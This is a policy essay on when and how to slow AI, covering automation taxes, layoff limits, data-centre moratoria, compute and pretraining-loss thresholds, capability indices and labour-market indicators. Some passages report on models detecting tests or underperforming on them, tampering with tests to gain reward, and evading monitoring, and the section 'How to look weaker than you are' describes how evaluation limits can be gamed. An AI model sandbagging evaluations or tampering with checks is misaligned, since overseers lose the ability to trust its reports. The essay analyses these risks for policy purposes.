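The best-known call to slow adoption comes from Jamie Dimon, who runs JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank. At Davos in January 2026, Computer Weekly reported, Dimon used the example of the country's two million commercial truck drivers. If driverless trucks arrived all at once, he said, people earning $150,000 a year might end up in jobs that pay $25,000, and there would be civil unrest. He proposed phasing in the trucks and retraining the drivers. He would even accept government limits on mass layoffs "if we have to do that to save society" (Fore, 2026, *JPMorgan CEO Jamie Dimon says he welcomes government ban on mass-firing people*).

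In February, Dimon returned to the example of driverless trucks. Fortune (2026) reported that he agreed they would save lives and fuel, but did not think this outweighed the harm of eliminating all the jobs at once. He wasn't asking for slower AI development and did not expect it, saying at Davos, "You're not going to slow it down."

A limit on mass layoffs could have applied to Block, Jack Dorsey's company. In February 2026, Dorsey announced that AI tools would let Block cut its staff from 10,000 to fewer than 6,000. But Dimon did not say how many layoffs are too many or how long a phase-in should last. The only warning sign he mentioned was unrest, and a slowdown triggered by unrest would start late.

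In The American Prospect, Representative Greg Casar proposed an AI tax aimed at companies that stand to make billions by laying people off, "both to slow down job loss and to fund a jobs program". These aims conflict somewhat, since a tax that prevents most layoffs will raise little money.

### Why firms may automate too fast

Dimon argues from public order and from what happens to the drivers. There is also an economic argument for slowing adoption, and it holds even if a government does not care about inequality.

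*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) models an economy with two occupations, one of which firms can automate. Automation raises total output but lowers wages in the automated occupation. Workers there can move to the other occupation, but only slowly. They have to wait for an opportunity and may spend time unemployed or retraining. Those who move become permanently less productive because some of their skills do not transfer.

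A displaced worker's income falls and later partly recovers. Ideally the worker would borrow during the bad years and repay in the better ones, but lenders are reluctant to lend against a job the worker doesn't have yet. The worker has to cut spending instead, so an extra dollar during the bad years is worth much more than an extra dollar later.

Firms take no account of this when they decide how fast to automate, because they discount future profits at the market interest rate. For illustration, suppose that delaying a machine by a year would leave a displaced worker $10,000 better off this year and $11,000 worse off next year. At an interest rate of 4 per cent, the later loss is worth about $10,600 today, which is more than the gain, so the delay looks wasteful. A worker desperate enough to borrow at 30 per cent, if anyone would lend, values the later loss at only about $8,500 and would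 prefer the delay. Since firms use the 4 per cent rate, they automate too soon.

Beraja and Zorzi conclude that if a government cannot get enough money to displaced workers, it should tax automation while those workers find new jobs and then stop. In a version of their model fitted to the US economy, including occupational wages since 1980, the best tax starts at roughly 5 per cent, rises to 7 per cent over a decade, and falls to about zero by year 25. The tax lengthens the half-life of automation, roughly the time until half of it has happened, from 16 years to 22.

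The gains are small, with overall welfare rising by 0.20 per cent. Workers in the automated occupations benefit as much as if their consumption rose by 0.80 per cent, which is $320 a year for someone who spends $40,000. Other workers lose 0.19 per cent and new generations 0.08 per cent. In a 2022 draft of the paper, Beraja and Zorzi estimated a much larger overall gain of 4 per cent.

The model gives a reason to slow adoption but doesn't identify a trigger, because its tax follows a timetable instead of responding to an indicator. It also assumes that displaced workers can eventually find other work. If AI could do nearly every job, a delay would postpone workers' loss of income, but they would still have few other jobs to move to.

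In *Optimal Gradualism*, Lehr and Restrepo (2024) calculate temporary taxes on automating routine jobs, to soften the unequal effects of automation. They apply the same formulas to trade and find that Colombia should have opened its economy more gradually in 1990.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models workers as firms' customers too, and its argument does not depend on borrowing. A firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving, while the loss of that worker's spending falls on all firms. With ten equal firms, each bears a tenth of the lost sales, and with a hundred, each bears a hundredth, so more competition makes the problem worse. Each firm has reason to keep automating even when it can see that the result will hurt owners as well as workers. This matters only if AI displaces people faster than they can find other work, which is a separate question.

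### Halts that end when society is ready

Other proposals start with a halt and would end it only once society is ready. The October 2025 statement on superintelligence requires scientific consensus and public buy-in, but it does not name a poll, a majority or a scientific body that could determine whether either condition has been met.

If it is unclear when a ban should end, the ban continues, whereas vagueness about when to start a slowdown, as in OpenAI's proposal, lets development continue. Someone who thinks superintelligence could kill everyone may consider a continued ban the right default, but a small group of dissenting scientists might be able to prolong it indefinitely.

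The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act sets a condition for ending its pause that is easier to check. Senator Bernie Sanders and Casar announced the Act on 3 September 2026 in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders' office. The Act would permanently ban superintelligence. It would also pause other advanced AI development until a federal regulator is "up and running" and has set clear rules and procedures for reviewing models, according to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

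This condition concerns one institution's readiness, and the summary includes no test of employment or public opinion. A new agency could also meet the condition without being ready, for example by publishing its rules before it had hired enough people to apply them.

Sanders's earlier U.S. Senate bill on data centres, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* from March 2026, does include labour conditions. It would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed laws to protect the public. These laws would have to include policies to prevent job displacement by AI and ensure that Americans share in the wealth of AI companies. They would also require federal approval of AI products before release. Any new data centre would have to create union jobs and win local consent, and could not raise electricity bills. Even with these laws in place, the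 moratorium would end only if Congress expressly terminated it.

The bill gives no figure for employment or wages. Congress could pass a policy against job displacement and lift the moratorium while unemployment was still rising, and if it passed nothing, the moratorium would continue even at full employment. The Secretary of Energy would have to report each quarter on jobs and wages at the data centres, but not on jobs that AI eliminates elsewhere.

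Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act in June, her office announced (*Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). The Associated Press reported that neither chamber was likely to advance the legislation (*Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, 2026).

A moratorium on data centres is also a poor way to slow job loss in particular. Companies use the same buildings to train models and to run them for customers, so a moratorium would restrict both. felipecalerof points out that it would also affect specialised scientific systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Amodei thinks public hostility to data centres largely expresses broader economic anxieties about AI. If so, a moratorium might satisfy the public for a while without doing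 much about those anxieties.

### Aid instead of a slowdown

Governments more often respond to bad employment figures by spending money. Since 1970, a US programme called Extended Benefits has given unemployed workers more weeks of benefits when their state's unemployment is high. Many newer proposals would respond similarly to unemployment caused by AI. According to Brookings, the subject was barely on the federal agenda before 2026.

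The most detailed proposal is the *Economic Policy Framework* that Anthropic (2026) published in June. Its "primary trigger" is the unemployment rate, which Anthropic chose because people understand it and governments measure it regularly. Anthropic also proposes that governments watch wages, underemployment, the share of adults in the labour force and the share of national income that goes to workers.

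At about 5 per cent unemployment, Anthropic recommends that the government prepare by opening investment accounts for citizens, topping up the pay of people who have to take worse jobs, and giving tax credits to companies that move staff into new roles. At about 10 per cent, the government would extend unemployment insurance automatically and help people who have exhausted their benefits or cannot find a first job. If unemployment rose above any level in US history, the government would have to replace income for a large share of the workforce, perhaps using new taxes on AI to pay for it.

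At the 10 per cent level, Anthropic also supports regulations and incentives that "manage the pace of displacement" at individual firms. It insists that these apply to all firms, because a firm that slowed alone would lose business to competitors. The framework does not specify what firms would have to do or when the rules would end. It is a little clearer about financial aid, since temporary support would stop as the labour market recovered.

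The rules would take effect only after severe damage. Gizmodo reported that US unemployment was 4.3 per cent when Anthropic published the framework. Since 1980, it has reached 10 per cent only in the downturns of 1982–83 and 2009 and during the 2020 pandemic. AI caused none of these increases, so a government would also need a way to tell how much of the unemployment was due to AI.

*A Plan for Economic Security in an AI Future* sets an even higher threshold. It proposes a tax that would start after six consecutive months of job disruption at levels "not seen since the Great Depression" and stop if people found new work. This is one of the few proposals with conditions for both starting and stopping, though its purpose is economic security rather than slowing AI.

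| Proposal | Indicator | Level | Response | Release condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman and Pachocki | Resilience, safety and alignment, with no measure | Blank | International slowdown of frontier development | Blank |
| Genewein and colleagues | Blank | Blank | Cap on the rate of AI progress | Blank |
| felipecalerof, on jobs | Unemployment and signs that AI is replacing workers | Blank | Tax on the use of AI | Blank |
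| Dimon | Risk of civil unrest | Blank | Phased adoption, and limits on mass layoffs if necessary | Blank |
| Casar's AI tax | Blank | Blank | Tax to slow layoffs and fund jobs | Blank |
| Beraja and Zorzi | None, as the tax follows a timetable | None | Tax on automation of up to 7 per cent | Tax reaches about zero by year 25 |
| Superintelligence statement | None, as the ban starts at once | None | Ban on developing superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public buy-in, with no measure of either |
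| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | None, as the pause starts at once | None | Pause in advanced AI development | A regulator is running and has set rules |
| Data Center Moratorium Act | None, as the halt starts at once | None | No building or upgrading of AI data centres | Congress passes the required laws and ends the halt |
| Anthropic, on displacement | Unemployment, with other signals | About 10 per cent | Rules for firms on the pace of displacement, alongside aid | Blank for the rules |
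| *A Plan for Economic Security in an AI Future* | Job disruption | Worst since the Great Depression, for six months | A tax | People find new jobs |

The main objection to slowing AI because of job losses is that aid and retraining cost less. A slowdown delays benefits for everyone, including patients waiting for a treatment, while aid can go to the people who lost their jobs. Beraja and Zorzi's model partly supports this objection, because their reason for slowing automation would disappear if the government could give displaced workers enough money when they needed it.

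Beraja and Zorzi also estimate that the average worker in an automated occupation would have to be paid about $20,000 to gain as much as they would from the tax. Paying that to Dimon's two million truck drivers would cost $40 billion, but it would replace only a small part of what each driver loses in his example, where pay falls by $125,000 a year. Across the whole economy, the payments would cost orders of magnitude more than the US budgets for Trade Adjustment Assistance, which supports workers who lose out to foreign trade. Beraja and Zorzi count that cost as a reason to slow automation, but a country that AI was making much richer could probably afford it.

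The usual reply is that aid may come too late. *Too Fast to Adjust* (2026), a working paper from the Inter-American Development Bank, models a retraining system with limited capacity. Suppose the system can retrain 100,000 people a year and AI displaces 500,000 in total. If the displacement is spread evenly over ten years, the system can keep up. If it happens over two years, 300,000 people are still waiting at the end of the second year, and the last of them finish three years later. In the paper's model, fast adoption overwhelms retraining and some workers leave the labour force for good, so more money afterwards would not bring them back.

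The American record partly supports this reply. During the pandemic, many states' unemployment systems took months to pay emergency extensions and made billions of dollars of improper payments, according to Anthropic. The Extended Benefits programme can start late, and Congress has repeatedly had to supplement it with emergency measures. Studies of traditional government retraining have found mixed results, although shorter programmes linked to particular employers have raised incomes significantly. Dimon called Trade Adjustment Assistance "incredibly poorly done".

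Falk and Tsoukalas's reply is more fundamental. In their model, only a tax on automation stops the excess automation. Universal basic income and retraining don't, however promptly they arrive, because a firm still saves money by replacing a worker who will receive aid. Cash can solve the problem if it is mainly that displaced workers cannot borrow, but not if it is mainly that firms ignore how their layoffs reduce other firms' sales.

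But delay is also a problem for slowdowns. Every state already has unemployment insurance, even if it works poorly, while Congress would have to create an automation tax or a layoff rule from scratch. A government that cannot send out benefits on time may also struggle to control the pace of automation at thousands of firms. The reply therefore supports preparing both kinds of measure in advance more than it supports relying on a slowdown.

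It is also a better argument for slowing adoption than for slowing development. A cap on AI progress would delay medical research and still let firms replace drivers with trucks that already work, whereas a rule on driverless trucks would protect drivers without that delay. Anthropic accepts that retraining and job matching may fail if AI becomes a general substitute for human labour, but even then it asks policymakers to consider the pace of AI's rollout rather than of its development.

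## Can dangerous capability be measured well enough, and can the measure be gamed?

Most thresholds that developers have adopted describe a danger in words, but tests produce scores. To decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, evaluators choose tasks that represent the danger and try to draw out the model's best performance on them. They then set the score that counts as crossing the threshold and decide how much error to allow for. Each of these steps can go wrong, so some people prefer to track a simpler number, such as the computing power used in training or the model's pretraining loss.

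### From a score to a yes or no

Evaluators can't directly test whether a model would help someone kill thousands of people, so they use a harmless task that resembles part of the work. The substitute is often too easy, as Karnofsky warned in 2024, and it gets easier as models improve. Once nearly every new model passes a test, the test is saturated and can't distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one. In February 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of its automated tests of AI research ability. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff instead, which provides useful opinions but doesn't test the model. None of the 16 thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools.

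A low score can also mean that the evaluators didn't bring out everything the model can do. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task once in ten tries on average. An evaluator who allows one try will record a failure nine times out of ten. An attacker who can try ten times, and can recognise a success, has a 65 per cent chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Better instructions and tools can also raise a score, and a model that refuses to answer may still be able to. Models may also detect that they are being tested, or underperform on the test. A test therefore shows only the least a model can do, so a low score doesn't prove that its full capability is below a threshold.

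The cut-off depends on whether a developer acts only when tests show that a model is dangerous, or acts unless tests show that it is safe. Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for chemical and biological weapons, although it had not established that the model had done so. OpenAI took a similar approach to biology with ChatGPT agent two months later. Requiring evidence of safety misses fewer dangerous models. But as tests saturate, developers can rule out less, and the trigger will eventually fire for nearly every new model, including harmless ones.

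Even a numerical threshold can be hard to apply. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a doubling of the pace of progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic publicly said AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. In a private version of the report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under two and called it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, read the private version and calculated that one of its leading indicators implied a 1.97-fold acceleration.

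That is 1.5 per cent short of the threshold, and no measure of research speed is that precise. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could help other developers speed up their work. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the company had reached the threshold.

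Combining many tests reduces the error but doesn't remove it. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each model, with a margin of error. GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026, scored 161.7, with a 90 per cent interval from 159.0 to 164.9. Claude Fable 5, released in June, scored 162.5, with a similar interval. A limit of 162 would have stopped Fable 5 and allowed GPT-5.5 Pro, even though the difference between their scores is much smaller than the uncertainty in either.

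A regulator could add a three-point safety buffer and act at 159, which would stop both, but the slowdown would start sooner. The best score rose by about three points between GPT-5.4 Pro in early March and GPT-5.5 Pro seven weeks later, so at that pace the buffer would bring the slowdown forward by about seven weeks.

### Computing power as a stand-in

Laws have mostly avoided these problems by counting the operations used in training. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵. Crossing these thresholds triggers safety duties, such as publishing a plan for managing risks, but doesn't by itself slow development.

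The laws count training compute in slightly different ways. California includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Reinforcement learning is the second stage of training, in which a model practises tasks and a scoring system rewards good answers. The EU counts training compute cumulatively and includes work to improve a model before release, such as generating synthetic training data. A model could therefore be under 10²⁶ by one count and over it by another.

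On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that these models included some that advanced the frontier, and that some used far less compute. McCandlish concluded that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations could miss strong models, and said that relying on it alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation.

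The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a post on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026)). California counts it too, so the two are comparable in that respect. But "most" allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov replied to the post that the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10²⁶. If so, Anthropic could still have duties under the California law because of those models, even if the threshold missed most of the others.

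Better algorithms are the main reason the line no longer separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the line for large developers tenfold, to 10²⁵. At that rate of progress, better algorithms would cancel out the cut in about 15 months.

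McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. Anthropic deserves credit for recommending a rule that would cover more of its own models. The prediction also shows a flaw in the measure, since an inefficient developer's model can cross the threshold while an efficient developer's stronger model stays below it.

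Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in a single training run, even if it did nothing to slow its research, 机器之心 reports. He still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

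These figures are a reason to cap all the computing power a company uses for research, as Lifland suggests, rather than single training runs. But that total is harder to check, because the same chips also serve customers and a company could exceed the cap by describing some of its research as customer use.

The disclosure is bad news for treaties. The LessWrong post argues that many proposed agreements assume inspectors can watch every cluster of chips large enough to train a dangerous model. If small clusters are enough, secret projects become easier. Nesov replied that this depends on how much computing power the dangerous abilities need. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, as Nesov guesses, algorithms three times as efficient would still need 10²⁶ to match it, and more to match its successors. On this view, a treaty would have more time.

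### What pretraining loss measures

Pretraining loss avoids the problem with algorithms, because it measures the result of training instead of the resources that went into it. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word). Developers then give it text it has not seen and record the probability, p, that it gave to each token that actually came next. For a text of n tokens:

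loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 to the four tokens in a text. Its loss is 1.04 and its perplexity is 2.83, which means its predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among 2.83 equally likely options. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. Each number determines the other, so a limit on one is also a limit on the other.

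Pachocki, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), proposed using this measure to compare developers and to inform shared safety standards. He argued that a model's intelligence comes mainly from learning to predict an enormous amount of text, and that most other methods only harness it. The measure sums up broad ability in one number, does not saturate as easily as ordinary tests, and could help reveal abilities that nobody has tested for. Developers can also calculate it before reinforcement learning, which may carry its own risks.

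OpenAI published its own figures along with the proposal, even though they show competitors where it stands. The log-perplexity, or loss, was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the drop from 0.99 to 0.76 means that perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity between 0.70 and 0.68.

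Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would promise not to cross shared limits until they understood their models' behaviour and could monitor it well enough. Stanciuc notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026) that Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be or when it should take effect.

Loss can be measured precisely, but choosing the level would still mean guessing where the danger starts, because a loss of 0.70 doesn't show which abilities a model will have. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale.

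There is less time for guessing than there was. Cotra and Denain, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), fitted a trend to OpenAI's figures and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. OpenAI has an unreleased model at 0.732. Getting from there to 0.70 would take about two and a half months at the recent rate, but 17 months at the old one. Negotiators who assumed the old rate would have set their first limit far too late.

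### Which model would a loss limit stop first?

Kaplan replied to Pachocki on 4 December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) praises loss as a research tool, partly because developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But Kaplan saw three drawbacks to using loss as a limit. The first is that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning. The evidence for this is a comparison of OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index, as 机器之心 reports them.

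| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

If developers had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, the limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher on the index. A limit of 0.87 would have allowed both models, and a limit of 0.903 would have stopped both. Because GPT-4.5 has the lower loss, no limit on loss can stop o3 while allowing GPT-4.5. A limit of 140 on the index would do that, and it would also separate o1 from GPT-4o, which can't be distinguished by loss.

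Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of about 0.279 but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5. thezvi observed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A loss limit would have missed almost all the progress that reasoning models made in that time.

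Stopping GPT-4.5 first is partly defensible. A limit on loss could be a limit on potential, since a developer can later apply reinforcement learning to a strong base model and get much more out of it. GPT-4.5 might then have scored low only because OpenAI had not yet done so. Pachocki proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", so Kaplan's example counts against using loss alone, which Pachocki did not suggest.

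About 52 per cent of recent progress in the best open models (with a range of 35 to 75 per cent) would have continued under a limit on loss, Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. The estimate is based on 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov fitted an equation that predicts a model's score on the Epoch index from its base model's log-perplexity and its release date. Among models with equal perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models over the same period.

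On these figures, a gain of 20 points would take 35 months under a cap instead of 18. Ivanov thinks a cap could achieve no more than this, and doubts that the result applies to the leading companies' models. If developers could no longer improve pretraining, they would put more money into reinforcement learning, which would probably speed up progress at a fixed perplexity. Ivanov still thinks that halving the pace could be worthwhile, and that it may even be the right amount of slowdown.

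### Why the companies' figures cannot be compared

Anthropic also published its losses, which are very different from OpenAI's. Claude 1, from March 2023, has a loss of 0.313, while GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, has a loss of 0.761. Taken at face value, these figures mean that an obsolete model predicts text far better than one of the strongest in the world.

The two companies measured different things. OpenAI used a small set of files from its own code, and code is often more predictable than ordinary prose. Companies also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the logarithms add up to 80 for each. If one company divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 80 longer ones, the first model's loss is 0.8 and the second's is 1.0. thezvi reports a concern that OpenAI's own series may not correct for the new tokenizer OpenAI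 adopted with GPT-4o.

Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve that part of the problem, and Ivanov made a similar correction. The choice of test text may matter less than critics fear. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that OpenAI's loss fell sharply partly because it was measured on code, which recent models train on more heavily. Ivanov measured perplexity on web pages, code and miscellaneous text, and the three sets of results agreed closely.

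A shared limit would still need a shared test, using text that no company had trained on. OpenAI can't give its private code to rivals, and a public collection would soon end up in training data, making the loss misleadingly low. An outside body could keep the text secret and run the test itself. Until one does, each company can set limits only on its own scale, and no one knows what loss at Anthropic would be equivalent to 0.70 at OpenAI.

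### How to look weaker than you are

Developers usually want high scores, but a limit gives them a reason to want low ones. Kaplan's second objection is that developers could make pretraining loss look worse with almost no effort. According to 机器之心, a developer could change how it adjusts the learning rate at the end of training, add a second training objective, or use a method such as text diffusion, which does not train a model to predict the next token. It could also let the format of the test text drift from the format of the model's training text. Any of these could raise the loss without weakening the finished model.

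The formula shows why this is possible. The correct next token adds 0.22 to the total if the model gives it a probability of 0.8, and 0.51 if the model gives it 0.6. The model ranks that token first either way, so someone who always takes its top choice would notice no difference. Ivanov's extreme case is a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives every Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could be as capable as any other model.

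This can happen without deliberate cheating. Engineers often choose between training methods that work about equally well, and once a limit exists, the one with the worse loss becomes more attractive. An auditor who looks only at the final number can't tell whether the company chose its method to evade the limit or for ordinary technical reasons.

Kaplan contrasts this with an index of finished models. To lower its score deliberately, a developer would have to make its product worse and lose customers, or lie, which auditors are more likely to detect. This argument is persuasive for models on sale but weaker for models that a company keeps for its own research, because no customer compares those with a rival's. A company could report how such a model performs with little reasoning time and few tools, while its researchers use it with plenty of both.

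The third objection is that a limit on loss could make AI more dangerous. Developers would apply more intensive reinforcement learning to smaller base models, and might move some ordinary text prediction into that stage to get around the limit. Kaplan worries about this because reinforcement learning amplifies mistakes in how developers reward a model. For instance, if a coding exercise rewards a model whenever the tests pass, the model may learn to tamper with the tests. Anthropic has thousands of these training environments, and 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

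Kaplan also compared four Claude models that went through the same later training. Automated audits gave them scores for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better:

| Model, from smallest to largest | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The models with stronger pretraining behaved better, which suggests that limiting pretraining could be counterproductive. But the evidence comes from four models made by one company, and Kaplan calls it preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most aware that it was being tested, so its score may overstate how well it behaves.

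Stronger pretraining may also worsen the monitoring problem that worries Pachocki, because OpenAI has found that models with a lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning. Kaplan accepts this but expects the models that do the monitoring to improve too. Neither company has shown which risk is greater. The disagreement matters for the choice of trigger, because a rule that limits only one stage of training will push work into the other.

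### What Kaplan would measure instead

Kaplan would keep pretraining loss as an early warning and also measure the finished model's general ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, including how much of the work humans still take part in. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes giving the public related figures on how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power.

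Kaplan suggests measuring general ability with an index like Epoch's. It estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, using a method from educational testing called item response theory. In a common version, the chance of a correct answer is 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)), so a model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has an even chance of answering it correctly. Because the method accounts for difficulty, it can compare models that took different tests, as the reference page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains.

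The same formula shows why an index needs a constant supply of harder tests. A model five units above a benchmark's difficulty gets 99.3 per cent of the questions right, and a model seven units above gets 99.9 per cent. On a test of 100 questions, chance could easily hide the difference. If nobody writes harder questions, the index stops rising while the models keep improving.

A limit based on an index also requires agreement on which version of the index to use. Fable 5 scores 162.5 on Epoch's public index but 169.9 on Anthropic's internal one, so a limit of 165 would stop the model only if the internal index were used. Part of the difference may come from how each organisation runs the tests. Anthropic tests its own models with their best internal settings but tests OpenAI's models as the public gets them, which also makes comparisons between the two companies' models unreliable.

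General ability is only loosely connected to particular dangers. A developer could remove most of a model's knowledge of viruses without changing its index score much, and a specialised biology model could be dangerous despite a low score. An index can show that models have become strong enough to need closer testing, but a slowdown trigger based on weapons capability would still need tests of weapons-related tasks, despite the difficulties of those tests.

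The other two measurements are closer to what Pachocki and Amodei fear, but they are harder to make. Testing whether a model can evade monitoring is difficult because a model that does it well may leave little evidence. Measuring how much AI speeds up research led to the dispute over whether 1.97 was really less than two. Kaplan therefore relies on outside evaluators, whom Amodei proposed placing inside companies and OpenAI has now also promised to admit. They could test unreleased models with the same tools and settings that researchers use, which would make it harder for a company to report results from a weakened version.

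## Can labour-market data show that AI is moving too fast?

Labour-market data can show that young people are finding it harder to get the kinds of jobs that AI can do, but not yet how much of this is due to AI. This difficulty barely affects the unemployment rate, the most familiar figure. The data also can't determine what counts as too fast, because a fall in employment in one occupation does less harm if people quickly find work in another.

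### What the candidate indicators measure

The table describes six possible indicators, using US figures where the details differ between countries. Jobs are "exposed" if AI could do many of their tasks.

| Indicator | What it captures | How often it appears | How much it changes later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | People without work who are looking for it, as a share of the labour force | Monthly | Very little, when statisticians update the seasonal adjustment each year |
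| Employment of young people in exposed jobs | How many hold such jobs, compared with young people in other jobs | Monthly, from private payroll records | By several points if researchers change their method |
| Hiring | People who start a job | Monthly, about five weeks late | Somewhat, the next month and again each year |
| Wages | Pay of people who have jobs | Monthly or quarterly | Little |
| Labour's share of income | How much of national income goes to workers instead of owners | Quarterly | Sometimes a lot, for years afterwards |
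| Productivity | Output per hour worked | Quarterly | Noticeably, whenever the output figures change |

The unemployment rate leaves out people who stop looking for work or stay in education because they don't expect to find any. Job counts avoid that problem, but statisticians revise them more. In September 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that it had overstated the number of jobs in March of that year by 911,000.

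Hiring usually responds earlier than employment, because a firm can stop recruiting without dismissing anyone. The Bank of Canada found that workers in occupations highly exposed to AI have faced a greater risk of unemployment since 2019, mainly because those without jobs have had more trouble finding one. They have not been losing or leaving jobs much more often than other workers. The monthly US hiring figures have no breakdown by age or occupation, so they can't show whether the drop in hiring is concentrated among young people in exposed occupations. The Census Bureau reports hires by age and industry, but only quarterly.

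Average wages can rise when low-paid jobs disappear. Suppose a firm employs ten juniors on $50,000 and ten seniors on $100,000, so average pay is $75,000. If five juniors leave and the firm doesn't replace them, the average rises to about $83,000, although nobody has had a raise.

Productivity and labour's share of income are slower indicators and harder to interpret. Labour's share can fall for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a rise in oil companies' profits. Productivity growth is one of the main benefits people hope to get from AI, so it would be a strange reason to slow AI down. Many firms are still waiting for that benefit. In a Banque de France survey from early 2026, Genre and Parpais (2026) found that 31 per cent of firms using generative AI had already seen productivity gains.

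Employment and output data are more informative when compared within the same industry. INSEE (2026), the French statistics institute, reported that employment in computer programming had fallen over the past two years in France and the United States while the value the industry produced had risen. Displacement by AI would produce this pattern, but it could also occur if firms had earlier hired too many programmers.

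### What studies found in 2026

The most detailed evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), updated in August. They used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. Their sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month. They divided occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and measured how employment in each changed after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

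Between 2022 and June 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. For every 100 young workers in the exposed occupations in 2022, there were 89 in June 2026, but there would have been 110 if those occupations had kept pace with the rest. The study's headline figure is this 19 per cent shortfall. About half of it comes from growth in the other occupations, so it doesn't mean that one young worker in five lost a job.

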